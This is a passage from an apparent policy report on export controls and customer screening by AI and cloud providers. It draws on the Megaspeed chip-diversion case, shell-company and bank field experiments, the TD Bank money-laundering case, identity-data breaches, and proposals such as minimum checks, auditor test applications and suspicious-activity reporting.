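Lawyers' descriptions also differ on whether the count combines all restricted customers or treats each separately. WilmerHale refers to the access restricted "companies" receive at a data centre, which suggests a combined count. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes computing power provided to "a" restricted company, which suggests a separate count for each. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 80 H100s from the same data centre, the data centre would need a licence only under the combined count. A combined count would also make splitting harder, because a provider with several small Chinese customers could cross the threshold by accepting one more.

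### Megaspeed

The usual identity checks would confirm that Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power for AI, is a real business, but it is harder to determine who controls it and who ultimately uses its chips. Megaspeed calls itself an Nvidia Cloud Partner on its website. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* cites Bloomberg reports that the company began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025.

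US officials have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed helped Chinese customers obtain restricted Nvidia chips, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, and Singapore is conducting its own. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and announced on November 12 that it had hired an American law firm to review its compliance and inventory all its chips.

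Control of Megaspeed is also in dispute. CNA's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) describes Alice Huang, a former executive, as the company's controlling shareholder. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025 and has no current role. Both statements could be true, since an executive can resign and keep her shares. A data centre or chip seller could not determine who controls the company from a list of current directors alone.

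Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* reports a more serious allegation by US officials, that Huang worked with China's Ministry of State Security to gather intelligence on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Beijing rejects the claim, and she has not commented publicly. The allegation is based on intelligence reports and would not by itself show that Megaspeed sent chips to China.

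On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, including its parent, Swiftdata, and several subsidiaries. BIS also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns and that had a financial arrangement with one of the subsidiaries. Anyone supplying these companies with items covered by the export regulations now needs a licence, which BIS will normally refuse.

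BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the listing rule does not state that any diversion took place. The listing is a finding about risk by a committee of government departments, not a verdict on the criminal allegations.

The listing makes a seller's decision simple, because the seller only has to recognise a name. But it came 17 months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, according to the Commerce and Justice Departments. Faisal reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's public directory still named Megaspeed as an official cloud partner. Another supplier that relied on the directory and the Entity List would have found no warning for most of those 17 months.

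During those months, the new rule would have required a seller to ask about Megaspeed's customers and their owners, and to treat a refusal to answer as a red flag. The seller could still have struggled to interpret honest answers. For example, a Singapore company's controlling shareholder might be a Chinese citizen. The note refers to where an owner is located or headquartered, so control by someone living in Shanghai would clearly be relevant, but if the same person lived in Singapore, nationality alone would not seem to count.

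BIS has partly avoided this problem by also requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. If the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, the seller can file monthly reports instead. The government would therefore examine a sale to a buyer like Megaspeed, and the seller's judgement about ownership would matter less. This may work better for disputed cases, since officials can use intelligence that a chip seller does not have, but many ordinary buyers in those countries also have to wait for a licence.

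### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access through the internet or cloud services to items covered by the export regulations, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that two Republicans and two Democrats sponsor the Senate version.

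The bill could reach much further than the November rule, which applies only to advanced AI chips in foreign data centres and to companies from certain countries. The bill's description of remote access has no such limits, so BIS might also use it to regulate other technology. It could also address the case of a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the bill is meant to clarify that export controls cover some foreign access to computing power hosted in the United States. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring expect cloud providers to need more thorough customer checks, though BIS would still have to decide what those checks should be.

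The main legal dispute is whether BIS needs the bill to authorise what it has already done. Its claim to existing authority is strongest when a company ships a chip, because export law already lets BIS require a licence based on who will use an item and for what. That authority is less certain when a chip has been in Malaysia for two years and only the tenant changes. The regulations already treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, which helps BIS. But a data centre operator could reply that it sold a service and transferred nothing, and BIS used to say such services were outside the regulations. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

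If the bill became law, it would give BIS a firmer basis for future rules on rentals but would not settle whether rentals in 2024 were lawful. A data centre might cite the bill as evidence that Congress thought the earlier law did not cover rentals. WilmerHale reported on November 18, 2026 that the bill had not become law. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

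## The case for leaving the detection method to the provider

The Red Flags Rule, the rules for bank programmes and the exemption in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal all let firms decide how to look for problem customers. The argument for giving AI and cloud providers the same freedom rests on five premises:

1. Evasion changes faster than rules do.
2. Providers know their services, and the signals those services produce, better than regulators do.
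3. Providers have enough reason to choose methods that work.
4. A supervisor can tell a good programme from a poor one.
5. Board approval makes someone answerable for the programme and secures money and staff for it.

The premises depend on one another, because a provider's knowledge is of little use if it has no reason to apply it. Supervisors and directors would then have to give it one, so their work matters most when misuse does not harm the provider. Most of the evidence comes from finance, where firms have worked under flexible rules for decades.

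### Evasion changes faster than rules

A fraudster can change tactics the day a provider starts blocking the old ones. A US agency usually has to propose a new rule, read the public's comments and publish a final version before anyone must comply. The Red Flags Rule took 16 months from proposal to publication, and the Commerce Department still had not finalized its cloud proposal almost three years after releasing it. A law that listed detection techniques would probably be based on frauds from several years earlier, and it would show fraudsters what to avoid.

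Suppose a rule required AI companies to reject a sign-up if three existing accounts used the same payment card. A fraudster who wanted 3,000 free trials would get 1,000 cards and open three accounts with each. A company that could set its own limit might lower it to two, start comparing devices, and keep both changes secret. The fraudster would discover the changes only by losing accounts, and by then the company could have changed the limit again.

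The speed of evasion is a good reason to let providers choose their own warning signs. The argument is convincing when applied to account fraud, and well-resourced actors also change some tactics quickly, as Alibaba reportedly did when Anthropic banned its accounts. But hiding behind a company is an old tactic. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) traces official warnings about untraceable shell companies back to at least the 1990s. A rule requiring cloud providers to ask who owns their largest customers would not have gone out of date since then, so the speed of evasion is a poor reason to let providers skip that question.

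A firm that is free to adapt its detection method may fail to. TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, could have improved its monitoring of suspicious transactions at any time, but the monitoring stayed "effectively static" from 2014 through 2022, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy violations*.

### Providers know their own services best

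A provider can see how customers sign up, pay and use its products, and it can test a new check on a few thousand of them before applying it to everyone. A regulator would have to learn the same things about dozens of companies whose products change every few months. It might not know, for instance, that students at one university often share a few network addresses. Fernhill, the imaginary AI company, overlooked this at first and then corrected its software.

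Almost all the information needed to detect account fraud is in the records of the provider or its payment company. With well-resourced actors, the provider's knowledge helps mainly in spotting suspicious behaviour. Anthropic detected the espionage group GTG-1002 from how it used Claude, which a regulator without access to the requests could not have done.

Providers know much less about who such customers are. A cloud provider might understand its own systems perfectly and still see Megaspeed as an ordinary Singapore company that paid for its chips. The suspicions about Megaspeed's owners and customers came partly from criminal investigators and intelligence reports, and a provider can't find that information in its logs. Other providers may hold the rest of the evidence. Regulators are better placed to identify which foreign companies or ownership structures deserve attention, even if they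 should leave software design to the provider.

### Providers have reason to choose methods that work

A company that loses money to fraud can measure its losses and wants to reduce them. It can try two detection methods, compare the losses under each, and keep the one that saves more than it costs. It also has a reason not to block honest customers, because it would lose their business. A regulator that chose one method for every company would struggle to do better.

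Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) had bank loan officers review real loan applications under randomly assigned pay schemes. One scheme paid officers for approving loans, another paid them only if the loans performed well, and a third also penalised them for defaults. Across 14,675 lending decisions, the officers who faced penalties put significantly more effort into screening and made more profitable loans. This supports the idea that people screen more carefully when they are penalised for mistakes, but the experiment concerned employees' pay and ordinary credit risk, so it doesn't show how whole companies respond to fraud.

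An AI company that bears the cost of abused free trials is in much the same position as the loan officers who faced penalties. The premise is weaker when access keys are stolen, because the customer may have to pay the bill. It is weakest when a well-resourced actor pays on time and harms somebody else, because the provider then resembles a loan officer who earns a bonus for every approval. Distillation is an exception because it harms the developer by helping a competitor copy its product.

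### The shell-company experiment

Firms that sell shell companies have long been in this position. They earn a fee for each company they set up and usually lose nothing if the buyer is a criminal. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, expects authorities to be able to find a company's real owner, but that often depends on whether the seller asked for identity documents.

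Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether sellers did so. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 sellers in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and what documents the buyer would need. They wrote several versions of the email and assigned them at random. In the low-risk version, the consultant came from a country such as Norway or New Zealand. In a version meant to suggest corruption, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. In another, meant to suggest terrorist financing, he came from a country such as Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions offered extra money for confidentiality or mentioned legal penalties.

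Among the sellers who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. The results below come from the researchers' international sample, which included only a few American firms. All percentages are shares of the emails sent. The remaining replies asked for documents without certification.

| Version of the email | Emails sent | Replied | Offered a company without ID | Asked for certified ID | Refused |
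|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk customer | 1,118 | 55.1% | 8.7% | 18.9% | 11.1% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 46.4% | 8.9% | 15.2% | 8.4% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 41.9% | 5.4% | 15.3% | 10.1% |
| Extra payment offered | 381 | 50.1% | 6.0% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Penalties mentioned | 383 | 50.4% | 7.6% | 15.9% | 7.6% |

A customer who looked corrupt was about as likely as a customer from Norway to get an offer without showing any identification. Sellers were more cautious about possible terrorists, mainly in that fewer replied to them. Of those that replied, 37% asked the terrorism-risk customer for certified documents, compared with 34% for the low-risk customer. Many of the firms that didn't reply were probably not screening anyone, because most of them also ignored a harmless follow-up question.

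Offering extra money made sellers less likely to demand certified documents, but also less likely to offer a company without any identification. Mentioning penalties did not make sellers more likely to follow the rules. In a separate American sample, naming the US tax authority reduced anonymous offers from 11.1% to 7.6% of emails but did not increase demands for proper identification (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2015, *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law*). This is poor evidence about how real penalties would work, because a line in a customer's email is a weak substitute for a visit from an inspector.

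In several countries that regulate these sellers, they almost always asked for identity documents. The United States did not license them, and only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the American sample asked for certified documents. A buyer would have had to approach more than 25 sellers in offshore centres to get an anonymous company, but only about 10 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Allred, Findley and colleagues also found in *Anonymous shell companies* that sellers in OECD countries complied less. Zimmerman concludes in *Brief 14*, a summary of the research, that sellers comply best where governments regulate and audit them, and that cost is probably not the main obstacle because poorer countries often did better than rich ones.

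In 2020 and 2021, the researchers repeated the test with more than 5,400 emails. The share of sellers offering a company without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share asking for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Findley and colleagues give the decline little weight because the list of sellers had changed between the tests. They are more confident that a decade of stricter rules had produced no visible improvement.

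These results are a warning about AI customers who pay their bills but harm someone else. They have little bearing on account fraud, where the seller often loses money. Frontier AI developers also differ from firms that sell companies in some helpful ways. There are fewer of them, they attract more public attention, and they can keep watching a customer after the sale. The experiment measured only whether sellers asked for documents, so a seller with a perfect score might still have accepted a forgery or the passport of someone acting for the real owner.

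### The bank experiment

Banks have more to lose than sellers of shell companies, because regulators inspect them and can impose large penalties. In the conference paper *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) tested whether banks check risky customers more strictly. They set up real companies in places ranging from New Zealand to Papua New Guinea, which is perceived as highly corrupt. They then sent 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks asking to open an account. Some emails said the owner wanted to remain secret. They also varied the companies' stated revenue from $500,000 to $30 million.

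Banks replied to 22.7% of the emails. Before the results were known, 116 scholars surveyed by the researchers predicted that banks would react strongly to risk. The conference paper called banks "remarkably insensitive" to risk, but the published version, *Banking Bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2025), concludes that they responded moderately, though the effects were small, and that a customer's revenue made no difference.

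In the earlier analysis, banks were more likely to refuse the riskiest customers, such as companies linked to Pakistan, but the banks willing to serve them made no more effort to identify their owners than they did for other customers. AI companies under a risk-based duty might do the same by refusing everyone from certain countries and giving everyone else an identical check. That would exclude honest customers without doing much to detect a shell company in an approved country.

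The researchers attribute the results to the way large organisations work. Banks write manuals and checklists so that thousands of employees will treat customers consistently. A flexible law lets the bank choose its methods, but the employee who opens the account may have no such choice. An AI company given the same flexibility could also write a checklist and never revise it. But it needs a checklist less than a bank does, because software can easily apply different checks to different accounts.

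The experiment's main weakness is that it covered only the first exchange of emails. A bank might send everyone the same list of documents and investigate the risky applicants later. There is some evidence that many banks don't investigate later either. Findley and colleagues cite a 2011 survey by the British regulator in which more than half of banks failed to carry out required extra checks on high-risk customers, and some excused the failure by saying the customers were "very nice".

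### Penalties, liability and reputation

A law could try to give providers the missing incentive by penalising them for weak screening. Suppose thorough checks on the owners of Fernhill's largest customers cost $3 million a year and would prevent one serious misuse every two years. Fernhill would then spend $6 million for each misuse prevented. If investigators had a 5% chance of tracing such a misuse to Fernhill and proving that its checks were inadequate, the penalty would have to be $120 million for the checks to pay for themselves.

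At a 5% chance of punishment, the $250,000 civil penalty in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would add only $12,500 to Fernhill's expected costs. The proposal's alternative, a penalty of twice the transaction's value, would be enough if the customer's contract were worth at least $60 million. Even this calculation leaves out the revenue Fernhill would lose by refusing the customer.

If the chance of punishment rose to 50%, a $12 million penalty would be enough. Better inspection can therefore be as effective as a much larger penalty, which would be consistent with the good record of countries that regulate sellers of shell companies. Inspection can also work before anyone is harmed, since an inspector can punish a firm for failing to carry out its checks.

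Letting victims sue would tie the provider's costs more closely to the damage. It would work best for stolen access keys, because the customer knows which company sent the bill and both sides can see when the spending jumped. If the law made providers bear part of that loss, they would have a stronger reason to pause accounts automatically, though customers might take less care of their keys.

A company that suffered a cyberattack would find it harder to sue. It might not know which AI model the attackers had used. It would also have to show that better screening would have prevented the attack, and the provider could reply that the attackers would have used an open-weight model instead.

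Concern for its reputation may motivate a developer to prevent misuse that courts and regulators cannot easily punish. A developer that sells to banks and governments does not want to become known as a supplier to hackers. But misuse hurts a developer's reputation only if the public learns about it, and a company that looks hard for state hackers and publishes what it finds may appear to have a bigger problem than one that never looks and so has nothing to report. Reputation is therefore a more dependable incentive when outsiders, such as fraud victims, can discover the failure themselves.

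### Whether a supervisor can recognise a poor programme

A supervisor can judge a programme without knowing which software is best. It can check whether the programme covers all of a firm's products, whether staff investigate the alerts, and whether managers fix problems that auditors report. Supervisors also see many firms, so they can notice one that spends or detects far less than its competitors.

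The TD Bank case supports part of this argument. In October 2024, the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to conspiring not to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering programme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* The bank had monitoring software and internal auditors, but it deliberately excluded most cheque activity, all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (a network for electronic payments) and many other transactions from its automated monitoring. From January 2018 to April 2024, it did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion.

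Someone could discover this gap without knowing how good the bank's software was. At that rate, the bank was monitoring only about $1.6 trillion of nearly $20 trillion. ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* reports that federal regulators and the bank's own auditors had identified concerns about its monitoring, but the bank did not fix the known weaknesses.

Three criminal networks exploited TD Bank's failures to move more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023, according to Legal Newsline's *TD Bank pleads guilty to money laundering conspiracy*. The operators deposited large sums of cash in accounts held in other people's names and gave gift cards to bank employees.

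TD Bank eventually agreed to pay about $3.09 billion to the Justice Department and financial regulators and accepted five years of probation, as Financial Services Perspectives (2024) reported. It must also pay for an independent monitor for three years. White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea by a Major Financial Institution* reports that the settlement also capped the bank's assets and limited its expansion, which may worry a growing company more than a fine.

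These measures came about ten years after the failures began. Supervisors often press banks in private, so they may have done more than the public record shows, but they did not get the bank to fix its monitoring in time. The case suggests that a supervisor can recognise a very poor programme and still fail to change it. It provides little evidence about the harder task of telling an adequate programme from a good one.

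For account fraud, a supervisor of AI companies could compare some results, such as disputed payments, complaints about hijacked accounts and the share of suspicious trial users who later paid. Differences between companies would still need explaining, since a company with many free trials will attract more abuse than one that sells only to large businesses.

A supervisor has much less evidence of how well a provider detects well-resourced actors. Suppose two cloud providers report that they found no customers secretly controlled by a foreign military. Their reports would look the same even if one had no such customers and the other had missed three. The supervisor could still ask how many large customers each provider had investigated and how many owners it had failed to identify. The answers would reveal a lack of effort, as in the TD Bank case, but not whether a provider's efforts had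 succeeded.

### Whether board approval secures resources

Board approval is supposed to secure a budget for screening and make named people answerable for it. American banks already need board approval for their anti-money-laundering programmes, so TD Bank is a reasonable test of whether the requirement works.

The bank's anti-money-laundering work did not get enough resources. According to Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution*, senior executives enforced what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which no budget, including the one for this work, was supposed to grow from year to year. The bank postponed and cancelled necessary projects. If prices rose by 3% a year, a flat budget would buy about 23% less after nine years, even before allowing for new products and more transactions.

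The Justice Department attributes these choices to senior executives, which leaves open how much the directors knew. If the directors knew that managers were cancelling important projects, they did not stop the cancellations, even though they were responsible for the programme. If they did not know, approving the programme had not given them the information they needed. A board that sees only the written policy cannot tell whether employees have the money to carry it out.

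After the case became public, Bharat Masrani, chief executive of the bank's parent group, apologised and said that the failures "took place on my watch", Westfair Online reported. An apology may make other chief executives more careful, but the bank paid the penalties, so much of the cost fell on its shareholders.

Board approval matters less for detecting account fraud than for detecting secret military customers, because fraud losses already appear in the company's accounts. A finance director who sees $2 million a month going to abused trials will probably pay for better detection without being told to. Secret military customers create no such loss in the accounts, so directors also have less information to judge how much money is needed to detect them.

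### What anti-money-laundering rules achieve

The evidence falls well short of showing that flexible programmes have reduced financial crime at a reasonable cost, which would have been a strong argument for copying them. Findley and colleagues point out that researchers do not know whether the worldwide system has reduced how much money criminals launder, partly because criminals hide it.

One study compared written rules with the behaviour of company sellers. Its data on written rules cover 61 countries and territories between 1990 and 2015. By 2015, even the lowest-scoring places had stricter rules than most of the best had in 1990. Sellers in places with stricter rules in 2010 also tended to comply more often, but the strictness of the rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance. The comparison cannot establish that the rules caused the better behaviour.

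Officials who oversee the system have been harsher. Marcus Pleyer, then president of FATF, said in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers "take a basic tick-box approach" and neglect the real risks. David Lewis, its executive secretary, spoke in 2019 of a "100% failure rate" in the preventive measures expected of banks. Both men were urging reform rather than reporting measurements, but they had good access to FATF's reviews of individual countries.

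The rules may still reduce financial crime. Some criminals may give up because they expect a bank to check them, and experiments with email enquiries would not count them. The shell-company and bank experiments also did not compare the cost of compliance with the crime it prevented. The evidence from finance therefore does not prove that a flexible duty would be worth its cost for AI and cloud companies.

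### The failures of prescribed methods

Supporters of flexible rules can reply that a prescribed method might work less well than one the provider chooses. Customers who know the threshold can stay below it to avoid attention, as bank customers did when they split payments to stay below $10,000. A front company that knows which documents are required can prepare them. A provider that has collected everything on the list may also feel less need to investigate a customer who still seems suspicious.

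Registers of company owners show how easily a requirement can become a formality. Britain requires companies to name their real owners in a public register, but Findley and colleagues reported in 2022 that companies did not have to provide proof. One entry named a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". An AI provider required to check its customers against such a register could comply fully without learning anything reliable about who owned them.

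Requiring better documents would not solve the whole problem. In about a third of their requests for identification, the banks in the experiment did not require documents from the company's actual owner, so a representative's passport would have been enough.

This objection is strongest against rules that prescribe a narrow technique. The tick-box habits Pleyer complained about developed in a system that was supposed to be risk-based, so freedom of method did not prevent them. Where governments regulated sellers of shell companies, a simple requirement to ask for identification seems to have changed how almost all of those sellers behaved.

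A check that evaders know about can still make evasion harder. A group that needs a director with a genuine passport has to find someone willing to take the risk, and investigators can question that person later. Like OpenAI's limit of one verification per person, this requirement hinders a fraudster who needs thousands of accounts far more than a state body that needs one.

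## Minimum checks, outside tests and shared intelligence, and what they cost

Providers that choose their own screening methods can still do too little about customers who pay on time but harm others. Lawmakers could respond by setting minimum checks, sending in test applicants, requiring reports to government, letting providers compare information about their customers, or passing on warnings from intelligence agencies. Other industries have used versions of all five. Each measure would help find a different kind of harmful customer, but part of the burden would fall on honest customers and small companies.

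### A fixed minimum for high-risk services

The law could name a few facts that a provider must establish before selling a high-risk service, such as a model that writes working attacks or the rental of several thousand AI chips, and leave everything else to the provider. These facts would be the customer's registered company name and number, the applicant's identity and authority to act for the company, who owns or controls the company, and whether any of these names appear on sanctions or export lists. Customer identification rules for banks already work in much the same way.

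Minimum checks would mainly catch customers who rely on providers not asking questions. Someone who signs up in the name of a company he doesn't work for would fail if the provider had to confirm his authority to act for it. The provider would also have to ask who owns the customer, a step that the exemption in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal might have let it skip. The email experiments with sellers of shell companies suggest that an enforced duty to ask for identification changes behaviour. The checks would still miss a customer who hides behind a willing front man.

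Collecting less information protects privacy but makes mistaken identity more likely. The credit bureau TransUnion once compared only first and last names when it warned lenders that a consumer might be on the Treasury's sanctions list. One car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because of such a warning. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that, of the 8,185 flagged people in the class, only the 1,853 whose reports had reached lenders could seek damages. Comparing dates of birth would probably have cleared many of the people flagged. A cloud provider that collected only names would expose less customer data in a breach, but it would make the same kind of mistake.

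Small providers would pay more per customer. Suppose a provider needs $200,000 a year for a compliance employee and a verification contract, plus $40 for each check. With 5,000 high-risk customers it would pay $80 per customer, and with 50 it would pay $4,040. The smaller provider might stop selling the service. Lawmakers could exempt small companies, but people trying to evade the checks could then buy from those companies. Requiring the minimum checks only for high-risk services avoids that problem, because a small company that sold only ordinary services would have no extra checks to do.

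### Stolen identity documents

IDScan.net, a Louisiana company, checks identity documents for car rental firms, retailers and cannabis shops. In September 2026 it confirmed that intruders may have copied customer data from its cloud platform, according to Help Net Security's *IDScan confirms breach after 153 million driver’s licenses leak on dark web* (2026). The journalist Brian Krebs had found a dark-web service offering scans of more than 153 million driving licences, 10 million identity cards and 3 million travel documents. He verified the data by searching for his own records and those of others who had agreed to the test.

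The number of victims is uncertain. The company's breach filing lists 13 million people, according to *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026). If the filing covers the same data as the 153 million licence scans that hackers offered for sale, there were almost 12 scans for each person. Some people probably appear many times, but the sellers may also have exaggerated or the filing may be incomplete. Victims could easily have missed the company's notice, because its web page was set to keep search engines from listing it, according to *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026).

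Biometric Update's *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* notes that the stolen scans came from physical cards people had handed to clerks. The breach shows how much data a verification company serving many clients can lose, but it doesn't show that online checks by AI companies are unsafe. A thief with a scan of a genuine licence also has a better chance of passing another company's identity check, so a breach can weaken the kind of check the scans were collected for.

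Security certificates do not remove this risk. Arlazarov writes in *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC* that IDScan.net listed several. He also cites the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, where a criminal appears to have paid support staff to collect customer data, including images of passports. Arlazarov's company sells software that checks documents on the customer's own device, so he has a commercial interest in arguing against central storage. But the incidents are on the public record, and the Coinbase case shows why defences against outsiders are not enough.

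Providers could reduce the damage from a breach by deleting documents sooner. When attackers broke into the UK's Legal Aid Agency in 2025, they took records dating back to 2007. The imaginary Fernhill would check about 18,000 developers a year under one of its two programmes. It would eventually hold 90,000 documents if it kept each for five years, but only about 1,500 if it deleted each after 30 days and kept just the result of the check. However, investigators who suspected a forgery after the document was deleted would have no image to examine.

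Since 2008, Illinois has required most private companies to destroy face scans and other biometric data once the data has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company. A similar retention limit for AI customers' data could treat the selfie and the document image differently from the customer's name, which is less useful to a forger and more useful to an investigator.

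Customers may not know what else a verification company does with their documents. Dagens, a news site, describes an anonymous investigation into Persona, an identity-verification company that OpenAI uses. According to Dagens, modern systems can compare a customer with sanctions lists, search for unfavourable news, calculate a fraud score and repeat the screening later. An anonymous investigation is weak evidence of what Persona does for any particular client. Customers would still benefit from knowing which checks a company runs, how long it keeps their face data and how they can correct an error. A law that made the checks compulsory could also require companies to give customers this information.

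### Proving one fact without revealing a name

A digital credential can let people prove that they meet a condition without handing over a full document. A government agency electronically signs a licence stored on someone's phone. With selective disclosure, the phone shares only the fact the provider requests, such as that the holder is over 18, and the provider checks the agency's signature. A zero-knowledge proof goes further by proving mathematically that a signed credential meets the condition without revealing the credential.

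An AI provider could use these methods to confirm that an applicant is an adult or holds a document from a supported country. The credential could also generate a code that is always the same for one person at one provider but different at every other provider. The provider could then limit each person to one verification without learning anyone's name.

The technique would do little against well-resourced actors. It can show that an applicant holds a genuine credential, but not that the applicant's company is independent of a foreign military. Sanctions lists consist of names, so a provider that never learns an applicant's name cannot check it against them in the usual way. Investigators would also need a way to identify a customer who later attacks a hospital, and any such method would reduce the privacy the credential offers.

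Several American states issue mobile driving licences, and airport security accepts many of them, so selective disclosure has been tested in person on a large scale. It is at an earlier stage for restricted AI models, and OpenAI's organisation check still rejects digital licences.

### Honest customers who cannot pass

Identity checks also reject people who have done nothing wrong. The US General Services Administration tested five commercial services that compare a selfie with an identity document, using 3,991 volunteers. One service performed about equally well for all demographic groups but rejected about 10% of genuine applicants. Another rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often than other applicants. At a 10% error rate, 1,800 of Fernhill's 18,000 developers would fail each year unless its staff reviewed the rejections.

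Others have no accepted document to submit. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Few of them are likely to want a restricted cybersecurity model, but many more people have documents that a service cannot read or does not recognise. A refugee with an expired passport, or a developer whose identity card is in a script the service does not support, could still prove who they are to a human reviewer.

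Providers can also save money by refusing a whole group instead of examining its members. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated from a survey that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had limited or refused accounts for types of customer they considered high-risk between 2014 and 2016. An AI provider under pressure could exclude every customer from Pakistan or every virologist. It would then have fewer difficult cases to explain to a supervisor, but honest scientists would lose a research tool, and a dishonest one could claim another profession.

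Limiting the checks to restricted functions is the simplest way to reduce this harm, because people who fail can still use the ordinary model. OpenAI already does this with thousands of security professionals. This limit doesn't help people who need the restricted functions for their work, and it helps others less if a provider keeps moving useful functions behind the check. A law could require providers to accept alternative evidence, such as a letter from a university, and to base a refusal on more than nationality or profession.

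Companies have also handled appeals in large numbers, as Anthropic has with its account bans. Appeals are less effective when the company gives no reasons or its staff cannot change the result, as with OpenAI's organisation check. A security researcher who wins an appeal after six weeks may also get access too late for it to be useful.

### Test applications by an auditor

An auditor can test a provider's screening by applying as a customer the provider should reject. The provider's senior managers would agree to the test without telling the employees who review applications. The auditor would apply in the name of an invented company, stop before using any restricted function, and report how far the application got.

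Test applications would be most useful for learning about well-resourced actors, because a provider rarely finds out which of its paying customers are fronts. A test application gives the provider a case with a known answer, and it gives a supervisor better evidence to judge than a written programme.

GAO investigators ran a similar test in 2007. They invented a company and applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to buy radioactive material. The commission approved the application within 28 days without a site visit. The investigators also applied to a state regulator using a second invented company, but withdrew the application after the regulator said it would inspect the premises. The test revealed a weakness that an auditor might have missed by reading the commission's procedures, and the state regulator's response suggested site visits as a remedy. A cloud provider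 could visit its 20 largest customers, but visiting 200,000 would be impractical.

A small number of tests gives only a rough measurement. If a provider refused 18 of 20 invented companies (90%), its true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If it refused all 20, it might still approve as many as 14% of similar applicants. A test of this size could show that a provider that approved 15 of the 20 screens poorly, but it could not reliably rank two good providers.

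The results would also overstate how well the provider screens customers. An auditor might spend a few weeks and a few thousand dollars on each invented company, while a state body could use a real business with years of honest accounts. The auditor could spend more on harder tests, perhaps by using a company that had been trading for some time. Public summaries would need to omit the methods, because evaders could use them to learn which applications succeed.

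Auditors need legal permission to submit test applications because applicants who give false information normally face consequences, as they do under OpenAI's Daybreak terms. A law could protect authorised auditors and limit which documents they may fabricate. The cost to each provider would be modest, since 20 test applications would add little work for a team that already reviews hundreds.

Auditors could also test for wrongful refusals by sending honest applicants who differ in one respect, such as nationality or having no employer. Housing investigators have used this method for decades. For a study published in 2013, the US housing department paid for more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. In each test, two people with similar finances but different ethnic backgrounds asked about the same home. The Supreme Court held in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982) that a tester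 given false information because of race could sue. If an AI provider had to publish the results of both kinds of test, it couldn't improve its score by refusing everyone who looked unusual.

### Reports of suspicious customers

A provider that suspects a customer may be unable to settle the matter alone. If it had to report such customers to government, officials could compare its report with intelligence and with other companies' reports. If a customer split its chip rentals among five data centre operators, each might have little reason for alarm, but an official who received five reports naming the same director might see the connection.

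American banks already file suspicious-activity reports with FinCEN, usually within 30 days of noticing suspicious activity. The law forbids them to tell the customer and protects them from lawsuits over what they report. In 2023 financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports. A bank faces a penalty if it fails to report a criminal but not if it reports an honest customer, so it has good reason to file when in doubt.

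An AI reporting duty could produce the same excess. The earlier calculation for rare customers showed that checking every account would produce thousands of false alarms and only a few correct ones, while checking applicants for restricted access would produce few enough alarms for officials to investigate them all. A reporting duty would therefore work best if it covered only high-risk services and required staff to review each alarm before reporting it.

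The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes a related argument in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The paper distinguishes compulsory reports of defined incidents from the voluntary exchange of early warnings. It recommends precise definitions because vague ones would produce many reports of little value. The arithmetic supports this recommendation, although the members have an interest in a narrow duty because they would have to file the reports.

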